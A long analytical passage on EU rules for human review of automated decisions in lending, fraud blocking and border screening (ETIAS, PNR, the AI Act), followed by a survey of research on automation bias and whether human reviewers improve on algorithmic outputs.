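Prompt notice helps borrowers notice errors sooner. Under the directive's preamble, a lender that refuses someone because of a database entry should also tell them, free of charge, the result of the search and which database it used. A borrower who learns on the first day that the problem is a debt in a particular agency's records can start to correct it the same day. But the lender can then take as long over the review as national law allows.

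Article 18(8) does not clearly limit the first two rights to the time after a refusal. A borrower who knows about them could arguably ask for an explanation and present her view as soon as the automated assessment is complete. If the bank's software sends the refusal seconds later, she will have no chance to do so before it arrives.

According to the European Union's recitals (2023) to the directive, a review should not necessarily lead to the lender granting credit. Article 18(6) allows a loan only if the assessment indicates that the consumer will probably repay it. The lender therefore cannot pay out the money provisionally while someone checks a bad score.

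When a lender mistakenly approves a loan, Article 18(7) prevents it from cancelling the concluded agreement because it assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. The rule protects people who have already made plans with the money. Someone who loses a purchase because of a wrong refusal has also relied on the bank to assess her correctly, but she has no equivalent protection.

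The directive also does not apply to loans secured by a mortgage on residential property, or to loans taken out to buy a home. Those fall under the Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014, which requires the lender to tell the applicant of a refusal without delay and to say if the decision was automated, but contains no comparable right to human review. Unless national law provides one, the woman in the mortgage case still has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

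How much these rights achieve depends on how often a review changes the result. The Wiesbaden court's phrase "in almost all cases" indicates that banks follow low scores closely, but the court was describing banking practice and did not count refusals. Its finding doesn't show how many refusals an employee reads beforehand or how many a later review reverses, and Article 18 does not require lenders to publish either figure. A reversal rate would also need dates to be informative, because a bank could reverse many refusals too late to help most of the applicants.

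### Refused on day 1, approved on day 20

A more detailed version of the mortgage case, with invented dates and amounts, shows what a late reversal repairs. A buyer needs a €240,000 mortgage to buy a flat, which the seller will hold for her until day 14. On day 1, the bank's software refuses her application because of someone else's debt.

The applicant complains to the bank on day 2. On day 4 the bank replies that the score came from an agency, and she contacts the agency on day 5. The agency deletes the debt on day 13 and tells the bank. The bank could still save the purchase by reopening the application that day, but her complaint is still in a queue. An officer approves the loan on day 20, six days after the seller's deadline.

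| Consequence of the refusal | Position on day 20 |
|---|---|
| The bank's records show a refusal | Repaired |
| The agency's file contains someone else's debt | Repaired, but by the agency on day 13 and not by the bank's reversal |
| Interest rates have risen by 0.2 percentage points | Remains, at a cost of about €480 in the first year, unless the bank honours the earlier rate |
| She paid €700 for a survey of the flat | Remains, but the bank or the agency could repay her |
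| A similar flat costs €8,000 more | Remains, and she would have to prove that the refusal caused the loss |
| She has lost this particular flat | Remains, and nobody can repair it |

Reversing the refusal repairs only what is listed in the first row. Even the approval may be worth less than it seems, because it is for a flat she can no longer buy. The bank will probably want a new valuation for another flat.

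Suppose instead that a man applies for €1,500 to replace a broken laptop, and the bank makes the same mistake and takes just as long to correct it. Later review is an adequate remedy for him, because buying the new laptop on a credit card at 18% interest until the loan arrives would cost him only about €14 in interest. He could also apply elsewhere within minutes, although another lender might get the same score from the same agency.

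Human review after a refusal has taken effect won't be adequate for every small loan. Someone with no credit card who needs €1,500 to repair their work van may lose a week's income. The loan amount is therefore a poor measure of urgency, and a lender would do better to ask applicants when they need the money and what happens if they don't get it.

The two directives give the laptop buyer a specific right to human review but not the home buyer, who loses far more from a late correction. The difference exists because the mortgage rules are nine years older, but it is hard to justify if review is meant to protect people from serious harm.

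The AI Act's coverage matches the stakes for applicants a little better. The European Commission treats mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not holiday loans or premium credit cards. A scoring system that its provider intends only for holiday loans is therefore not high-risk.

Software that handles complaints after a loan decision usually isn't high-risk either, as long as it doesn't reassess creditworthiness. This omission is more serious. In the day-20 example, the complaint spent the decisive week waiting in the bank's queue. If software had put it at the back of that queue, the Act would not have required anyone to be able to override the ranking.

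### Fraud checks and blocked accounts

The European Commission interprets the fraud exclusion in Annex III's entry on creditworthiness narrowly. The exclusion covers only systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, so a bank can't exempt its credit model by adding a fraud check. But a system that qualifies stays outside the high-risk class even if the bank uses its output when assessing creditworthiness.

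Suppose instead that the woman in the mortgage case has no incorrect debt on her file, but a fraud model wrongly flags her payslip as forged. The bank's software refuses her application within seconds. She loses the flat on Friday, as before, but Article 14 would not apply to the fraud model.

An automatic account block would be outside the credit entry even without the exclusion for detecting financial fraud, because a system that reacts to an unusual payment doesn't assess whether the customer can repay a loan. The European Commission does not count money laundering as financial fraud, but systems that look for it are still not high-risk unless they also help to assess creditworthiness.

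The Act's preamble refers to fraud detection systems that EU law provides for, with little explanation of why they should be exempt. There are good practical reasons to exempt them. An instant bank transfer arrives within ten seconds, and a thief can move the money on before anyone has looked at the case. Waiting for human review can therefore make the victim's loss permanent, whereas a wrongly blocked customer can usually get access again.

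This is a convincing argument for letting software block a payment before review, but a less convincing one for exempting the software from Article 14, which does not generally require prior review. If a fraud system were classed as high-risk, it could still block accounts instantly, but its provider would have to design it so that a person could effectively oversee the blocks and lift a wrong one. A customer whose rent is due that afternoon needs that protection. The exemption does save banks the cost of complying with the other high-risk duties for systems they update constantly as criminals change their methods.

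The rules for other sectors make the exclusion harder to defend. The European Commission classifies a system that flags possible fraud in public benefit applications as high-risk, even though a case handler examines every flagged claim. It reasons that a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay or suspension. A bank's fraud flag can have the same effects on someone's salary. The rules for life and health insurance also have no such exclusion. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that an insurer's risk assessment system remains high-risk if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud function is really a separate system.

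That condition could cause problems in banking too. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that financial companies already struggle to tell where one AI system ends and another begins. If a program both checks documents for forgery and predicts repayment, the bank and its regulator may disagree about whether it contains an exempt fraud-detection system or is a single high-risk system.

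Someone whose account the bank has blocked can still rely on the GDPR. A block that stops a person from paying rent can significantly affect them, so Article 22 may apply if no employee was meaningfully involved. But the GDPR's preamble specifically mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. The Consumer Credit Directive's preamble likewise states that a lender may suspend access to an open-ended credit line on suspicion of fraud, if the contract allows it. Where such an exception applies, the customer generally gets human review only after the block, possibly weeks after the rent was due.

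## Border checks and flagged travellers

Both of the EU's main schemes for screening air passengers require a human to examine a match before an authority decides against the traveller. But check-in closes at a fixed time, and an airline will not hold a plane while an official works out whether the traveller is the person in a record or just someone with the same name. The traveller can therefore still be harmed before the examination is finished.

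One scheme is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), under which visitors who don't need a visa will apply online for permission to travel. The other uses passenger name records (PNR), the booking data that airlines hold, such as names, itineraries, and payment and baggage details.

### How ETIAS handles an application

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) lays down the procedure.

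1. The traveller fills in a form and pays a fee. The system checks that the form is complete and opens a file.
2. Software compares the file with EU databases of wanted people, lost passports, refused entries, overstays, visas and asylum seekers, and with Europol and Interpol data. It also compares the file with a watchlist and with "specific risk indicators", which combine characteristics such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation.
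3. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation by itself.
4. If there is a match, called a hit, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit have 12 hours to check it. The unit belongs to Frontex, the EU's border agency. If the data turn out not to correspond and there is no other hit, staff delete the false hit and the system issues the authorisation.
5. If the match is real, or the applicant's identity remains doubtful, the file goes to a national unit, usually in the country whose data caused the hit. An official there decides.

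The software can therefore approve a traveller on its own but cannot refuse one. How freely an official can override a hit depends on the type of hit. Under Article 26 of the regulation, the national unit must assess any hit on a risk indicator individually and may not refuse automatically. But if the applicant really is the subject of an alert refusing entry, or uses a passport that a country has reported stolen, the unit has to refuse. In those cases, the official can correct a mistaken identity but cannot decide that the alert was unjustified.

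The whole procedure should normally take no more than 96 hours, but it can take longer if the official asks for documents or an interview. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1028* (2021) requires the software to always show staff how much time they have left before each deadline. This is a sensible feature that would also have helped the bank in the mortgage case. However, the application form doesn't ask when the traveller is flying, so the official sees the time left before the legal deadline, which may be days after the plane has left.

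### What is in operation

ETIAS has not started. The EU postponed it indefinitely in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributes the delay to technical failures in the separate Entry/Exit System. By mid-October ETIAS still had no launch date, and Rowland, in *ETIAS* (2026), considered a start in 2026 unlikely.

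The Entry/Exit System records when non-EU nationals on short stays enter and leave 29 European countries, and stores their facial images and fingerprints. The Brussels Times reports in *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026) that the system began in October 2025. The Commission describes it as fully operational since 10 April 2026, but Corry reports in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* (2026) that nine countries may delay full enforcement, although the formal grace period ended on 6 September.

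By late September the system had registered 210 million entries and 70,000 refusals, according to Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026). That is about one refusal for every 3,000 entries. These figures don't show how many refusals began with an automated alert or how many were mistakes.

Missing travel records, which made parents appear to have stayed abroad in HMRC's child benefit checks, can also cause mistakes at the border. EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026) cites a report by the British consumer organisation Which?, which heard from dozens of readers. If the system misses someone's departure, a one-week holiday can look like a stay beyond the 90-day limit. The traveller may not learn of this until a border guard asks about it on the next visit.

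Travellers can ask the national data authorities to correct the record. At the border, the Schengen Borders Code lets them rebut a suspected overstay with credible evidence, such as transport tickets, so it is worth keeping old boarding passes at least until the system becomes more reliable. Once ETIAS starts, it will compare every applicant with the overstays in the Entry/Exit System, so a missed exit could also cause a hit months later.

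### How police units screen bookings

The PNR Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/681) has applied since May 2018. According to a European Commission staff working document (2020), airlines send booking data to a national Passenger Information Unit 48 to 24 hours before departure. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria that officials set in advance. A passenger might match the criteria by taking a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, or by carrying luggage that doesn't fit the length of the trip.

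An officer in the unit then reviews each hit individually. The passenger's information goes to the police, customs or another authority only if the officer confirms the hit. That authority decides whether to act, for example by questioning the passenger on arrival. It must not take a decision that significantly affects someone solely because of the automated result.

Both schemes are gates in Baum and Laux's sense. ETIAS holds back a permission that the traveller needs, much like the mortgage approval. Under the PNR scheme, only a suspicion is pending, so nothing happens to the passenger before an officer reviews it.

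### The Court of Justice on false matches

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged Belgium's PNR law and the EU directive it implements. On 21 June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly (CJEU, 2022). The court found that the scheme seriously interferes with privacy because it screens everyone who flies into or out of the EU, and accepted that software working with unverified booking data makes many mistakes. The scheme's suitability therefore "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

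According to the judgment, at least five out of six people whom the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were found on review to be incorrect matches. This figure comes from the Commission's working document and can be checked against the underlying percentages.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers whom the software flagged | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers whom units passed on after review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
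| Flagged passengers whom units did not pass on | 84% | 81% |

Five out of six is 83%, so the 2018 figure matches and the 2019 figure is slightly lower. The difference hardly affects the judges' argument. At the 2019 rates, the software would flag about one passenger on each flight of 180 people, and officers would pass on about one passenger for every five flights.

It is less certain what the discarded hits were. Some were plainly cases of mistaken identity. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports 78,179 "technical hits" in Germany in 2020 and explains that similar names often cause false hits, partly because booking data frequently lack a date of birth. But an officer may also discard a hit on the right person because there is no reason to act on it. In its *Review of Directive 2016/681* (2020), the European Commission warns that countries compile these statistics differently.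 There appear to be no newer figures for the whole EU.

The judges also ruled that a unit may pass on a hit only if it reviews the hit and finds a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. Countries must give the units enough staff and the reviewing officers clear criteria, and units must document their reviews. If the officer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the officer's conclusion. A passenger who wants to go to court must be able to understand how the screening criteria work, although the authorities need not disclose the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure.

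The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The CJEU concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. The court added that it may be impossible to find out why such a system flagged someone. There would then be no reasons for an officer to review or for the passenger to contest.

That argument applies to more systems than the ban does. A model that engineers train once and then freeze does not change its criteria, but an officer may be just as unable to tell why it picked out a particular passenger. The judgment doesn't clearly settle whether a police unit may use such a model.

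It also does not set a deadline for the review. Belgian law gives the unit 24 hours from the automated notification, which will often allow the review to finish before departure if the booking data arrive a day or two ahead.

The directive also helps frequent flyers who share a name with a suspect. If an officer finds that a hit was false, the unit may keep that result for as long as it holds the underlying booking data, so that the software does not flag the same person again. Such a lasting correction could have helped Rahinah Ibrahim after she was mistakenly placed on the no-fly list.

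### Where harm can still come first

An airline is often the first organisation to act on a missing travel authorisation. Once ETIAS is running, Article 45 of the ETIAS Regulation will require carriers to check each passenger's status before boarding. They will receive only "OK" or "NOT OK" in reply. The check-in agent cannot review the decision or see whether the traveller is a suspected terrorist, has a false hit waiting for review or simply forgot to apply. An airline that carries someone without an authorisation risks a penalty and may have to fly the person back, so the agent has a strong reason to refuse boarding.

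A border guard who sees an alert at passport control can examine it at once, but the traveller has to wait while the guard calls the authority that entered the alert. Ibrahim's first check at San Francisco took about two hours, which is quite fast for a review but longer than many flight connections.

An alert can also reach other countries before anyone corrects it. According to the European Commission, some Passenger Information Units treat a watch-list hit as a sign that the data are relevant to another country, while others assess each case. By 2020, many countries had never sent data to another on their own initiative, so this route was used less than the law allowed.

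ETIAS has stronger protection here. Staff at the Central Unit must confirm a match before the system notifies the country that entered the alert. The notification can include the traveller's home address and first destination. But an ETIAS refusal can cause a hit when the traveller applies again. The regulation limits this by requiring the system to delete the file on a refused application within seven days if the data behind the refusal are removed from the original database. If a country corrects a false alert, the traveller would therefore not have to get the copy in ETIAS removed separately. The deletion would not reverse a decision that another authority had already made because of the refusal.

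Border checks can make people late even if no system flags them. If a passenger misses a flight because of the queue, there is no wrong output for anyone to override. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, compared flight delays in the summers of 2025 and 2026, as Corry (2026) reports in *EUROCONTROL data snapshot examines EES impact on flight delays*. Delays varied more for flights leaving the Schengen area, whose passengers go through the new checks, than for flights within it. In several countries the effect was larger before midday.

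### A false match two hours before departure

Suppose ETIAS is in operation. A Canadian man is flying from Montreal to Brussels for his sister's wedding the next day. At the airport he learns that he needs an authorisation and applies on his phone two hours before departure. He has the same name and year of birth as a man Belgium has banned from entering, so the software reports a hit.

Suppose instead that the Belgian Passenger Information Unit's software flags his booking at the same moment and for the same reason. Each column shows what happens under one scheme, assuming the other does not exist.

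| Hours after the hit | Passenger name records | ETIAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody tells him or the airline about the hit | The system withholds the authorisation and emails him that he has applied |
| 1 | The airline checks him in | The airline's query returns "NOT OK", and it turns him away |
| 2 | The plane leaves with him on board | The plane leaves without him |
| 7 | An officer compares the passport details and discards the hit | An official compares the passport details and deletes the hit, and the system issues the authorisation |
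| 9 | He lands in Brussels | He is in Montreal with a valid authorisation |

Both reviewers reached the right conclusion within their deadlines, which were 24 hours in Belgium and 12 hours for the ETIAS Central Unit. Under ETIAS, the traveller still missed the wedding, because his intervention window was one hour, the time until check-in closed, and the next flight left too late.

An official might need only a few minutes to make the comparison, because an ETIAS application contains a full date of birth, a place of birth and a passport number. The other six hours and fifty minutes were waiting time. The Central Unit could have put his application first only if it had known when he was flying, and the form had no field for this.

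Under the PNR scheme, a hurried review would have been more dangerous for the traveller than a slow one. His booking lacked a date of birth, so an officer who glanced at the matching names after ten minutes could easily have confirmed the hit by mistake. Police could then have met him at the gate in Brussels and questioned him during the ceremony.

The simplest remedy is to apply early. An authorisation will normally last three years, so most trips won't need a new application, and an official could fairly say that the man should have applied when he bought his ticket. That argument will be less convincing in the first months after the launch, when many visitors won't have heard of ETIAS.

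Under Article 44, a country can also issue an authorisation for its own territory on humanitarian grounds before the manual assessment is finished. A wedding would be unlikely to qualify. Someone with a dying parent might, but would still have to find out about the exception and persuade an official within the hour.

### Speed, scale and prior review

Border and police authorities argue that they cannot screen travellers on this scale without software. In 2019, the software flagged 5,900 of every million passengers. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing those 5,900 would take about 980 hours, or 140 seven-hour days. Reviewing all one million would take nearly 24,000 such days.

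They also argue that getting data early gives them time to act. The Commission describes a fugitive with a six-year sentence for drug offences. Police arrested the fugitive on arrival because the unit had received the booking at least a day before. In another case, booking data showed that three children were travelling alone. The authorities at their destination checked the person waiting for them, who turned out to be a convicted sex offender. In both cases, a check after the journey would have come too late, much as a late override is useless to a wrongly flagged passenger.

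These examples show that screening can work, but not how often it does. The European Commission concedes that it is often impossible to separate the contribution of booking data from that of other evidence. Supporters also point to the small share of passengers whom units pass on, which was 0.11% in 2019. That figure reflects how many hits the reviewers removed, so it supports the human check at least as much as the software.

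The Court of Justice accepts screening provided that prior review works, but EDRi objects to the screening itself. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), EDRi regrets that the judges upheld the directive. Prior review cannot prevent the intrusion, because an officer who discards a false hit has still examined the travel plans of someone who gave no cause for suspicion.

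Speed and prior human review conflict less than the debate suggests. Booking data usually arrive a day or more before the flight, so a unit with enough officers has time for a six-minute or even a one-hour review. They do conflict for late ETIAS applications and for alerts that appear only when the traveller reaches the border.

Getting data earlier could shrink that second group. On 1 December 2026 the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed on a law for an EU travel app. *EU agrees on digital travel system to make travel easier* (Council of the EU, 2026) presents it as good for both convenience and security. If travellers use the app to send their passport details before they leave home, border guards could resolve some false matches before those travellers reach the airport. This requires someone to review each hit when it comes in, rather than when the traveller arrives.

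### What the AI Act adds

Much of this software may not count as AI under the Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that checks passport numbers against a list of stolen passports is almost certainly excluded. A program that matches names despite different spellings probably is too, unless engineers trained it on examples. Face recognition depends on trained models and is clearly AI.

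| Tool | Is it an AI system? | If so, is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing names or passport numbers with a list | Probably not, if people wrote all the rules | Depends on what it is for |
| Comparing a traveller's face with their own passport photo | Yes | Probably not, because it only verifies identity |
| Searching a database for a traveller's face or fingerprints | Yes | Yes, if it is meant to identify people at the border |
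| ETIAS risk indicators | Depends on how officials derive and apply them | Yes, because they assess the risk a traveller poses |
| PNR criteria | Probably not, if officers wrote them | Very likely, under the entries on law enforcement |

The ETIAS risk indicators are the hardest to classify. Officials derive them from statistics on overstays, refusals and security threats, and software applies them to individual applicants. This closely resembles the combination of overstay rates and a rules engine that the Commission's draft guidelines treat as high-risk. But the Act may not apply to the indicators if no part of ETIAS infers anything from data.

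For passenger name records, the ban on self-learning criteria pushes passenger information units towards rules written by people, and the AI Act does not cover software that only applies such rules. Passengers don't lose much protection as a result, because the PNR Directive already requires human review of every hit before action is taken. Article 14 of the Act clearly requires such prior review only for remote biometric identification.

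Article 14(5), the Act's two-person check, would not help the man in the wedding example, because the software matched his name and not his face. The check would not normally apply at a border kiosk either, because a traveller who puts four fingers on a scanner is taking an active part, so the identification is not remote. It could apply to a camera in a departure hall that compares passers-by with a watch list.

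Suppose such a camera wrongly identifies a woman 40 minutes before her flight, and the only officer on duty needs half an hour to reach a qualified colleague. Under the two-person rule, nobody may act on the match in the meantime, so she carries on to her gate. If EU or national law applies the exception to border control, the officer may be able to stop her immediately. The exception therefore helps the authority avoid losing a suspect, but it could make a wrongly identified traveller miss a flight. The protection a second officer offers also depends on how reliably people compare faces.

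The AI Act's requirements for the EU's own databases are still years away. Annex X lists the Schengen Information System, the Visa Information System, the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS, among others. The 2026 amendment did not change their deadline, so any AI components of the Entry/Exit System, which is already in service, must comply by 31 December 2030. National PNR systems are not on the list, so any high-risk AI already in use there must meet the slightly earlier deadline for public authorities.

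The deadline for ETIAS to meet Article 14 may depend on how long its launch is delayed. If it starts in spring 2027, any high-risk AI in it can operate for more than three years before it has to comply. If it launches after 2 August 2027, the special deadline for Annex X systems would no longer cover it, provided that "put into service" means the public launch and not an earlier delivery of the software. If it launches on or after 2 December 2027, it would have to comply from its first day.

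## How well human reviewers catch errors

An officer who checks a facial recognition match before anyone stops the traveller can still prevent harm, but only by noticing that the match is wrong. Fussey and Murray (2020) studied London police officers who used live facial recognition. Green (2021) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, even though their job was to check the matches and nobody required them to accept any.

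Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated systems automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when someone follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, a credit officer makes an error of commission by confirming a refusal even though the date of birth on the debt record doesn't match the applicant's passport.

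If the file doesn't show the date of birth, an officer who confirms the refusal needs better information rather than more scepticism, because the officer hasn't relied too much on the system.

### Why reviewers agree with a wrong output

Time pressure is the most obvious cause of automation bias, because an officer with one minute per file can do little more than read the system's score. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* lists workload, tiredness and task complexity among the factors that psychologists associate with the bias.

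Checking is also harder when the reviewer lacks the data behind an output, as bank officers do when they work with purchased credit scores. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on clinicians, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Even a reviewer who doesn't trust the software at all has a reason to agree with it, because disagreeing takes more effort and can be riskier for the reviewer. If a loan officer overrides the software's refusal and the borrower stops paying, the bank can attribute the loss to that officer. If the officer confirms a wrong refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and the bank may never find out about the mistake.

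Finally, reviewers who rarely see an error stop expecting one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
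|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to these errors, because every radiologist saw them. The problem could be worse in practice, because these radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in almost a third of cases, while a reviewer at a bank with a good model might go days without seeing one.

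### Recruiters and lenders

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken an addition test, or had decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

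One group decided without AI recommendations. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians.

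The professionals did often reject the AI's recommendations, but not in a way that removed the discrimination. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it does better than people.

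The experiment paid participants for picking productive applicants, not for treating people fairly, which limits what it can show. But employers often reward the same thing. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when they should override a recommendation and whether their past decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination, and recommends giving reviewers clear guidelines on overriding and data on their own performance.

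People followed the AI much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025). The 528 participants completed 1,526 scenarios, and in each they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

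The candidates had similar qualifications, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and doing so gave them an easy way to choose. A reviewer who sees a strong reason to disagree may be more likely to resist the AI's recommendation. But applicants near a bank's cut-off also look much alike, and a biased recommendation could easily determine the outcome in those cases.

### Doctors who knew the risks

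Even people trained to use AI can be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

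Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. The errors lowered the average score even though, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

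*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI support reduced accuracy below the level people reached without support. Bank officers may therefore make worse decisions when shown a wrong score than when shown no score.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison doesn't show how they would have responded to a seriously wrong assessment.

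### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that lawmakers require human oversight without evidence that it works. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms and found three approaches to human oversight.

Some rules restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that an agency can avoid such rules by adding a person who approves everything. Green also argues that human intervention on request often comes too late to help.

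Other policies leave the final decision to an official's discretion. For these policies, Green relies on research showing that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

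The strictest policies ask for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that reviewers can override the system, understand it and consider all relevant information. Green answers that judges can already override risk scores, that explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and that automation bias persists even when people are trained and told to check.

Requiring human oversight that doesn't work can do harm, because the requirement makes a bad system look safe enough to use. Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all. Policies that require oversight also shift responsibility to frontline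 staff.

This is a strong argument against treating a reviewer as a substitute for an accurate system, but a weaker one for the claim that reviewers can't catch errors. Green's evidence on officials dates from before 2022, and much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. It is easier to check whether a debt belongs to a particular applicant, because documents can settle it. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

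Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification. He doesn't want governments to drop human review and leave decisions to software.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, direct a similar criticism at companies and researchers. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without specifying what the person does. A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, since information flows to the operator and instructions flow back, but a loan decision has no such return path. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, they regard the phrase as probable humanwashing.

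### Do people improve on the system?

The best-known summary of the experiments is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

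People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

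The overall pattern hasn't changed with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their study in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

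Some recent studies find that people working with an AI do better than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly by themselves. Working with a chatbot raised their performance by 16 or 24 percentage points, depending on the model, and people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. But they could question the chatbot and develop an answer with it, which is quite different from approving or rejecting a finished decision. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* likewise reports that combining human and AI diagnoses helps most with open-ended questions and less with yes/no decisions, which are the kind a reviewer faces when confirming or cancelling a refusal.

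These results suggest that if a bank's model is more accurate than its officers, their changes to its outputs may reduce accuracy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), which uses seven clinical datasets, also finds that people and AI together do better only if the people correct the AI's errors, which is not guaranteed when the AI is strong.

But average accuracy counts every mistake equally. An officer who keeps one buyer from losing a flat but wrongly approves two laptop loans has lowered accuracy, yet may have prevented more harm than they caused. Reviewers may also have information the system lacks. In the mortgage case, the employee could correct the refusal because the applicant had told the bank about the debt.

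### What seems to help

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most experiments test it under poor conditions. For example, reviewers often aren't told whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback, although the evidence is tentative. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with better results when people also got feedback and worse results when they didn't.

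This could explain why research on explanations is so inconsistent. An officer who reads that "high existing debt" caused a refusal may find this convincing, but one who has also learned that a tenth of those debts belonged to someone else knows what to check. Feedback may not always be enough, though. A Parliament Magazine opinion piece calling for the AI Act to require tests of oversight describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

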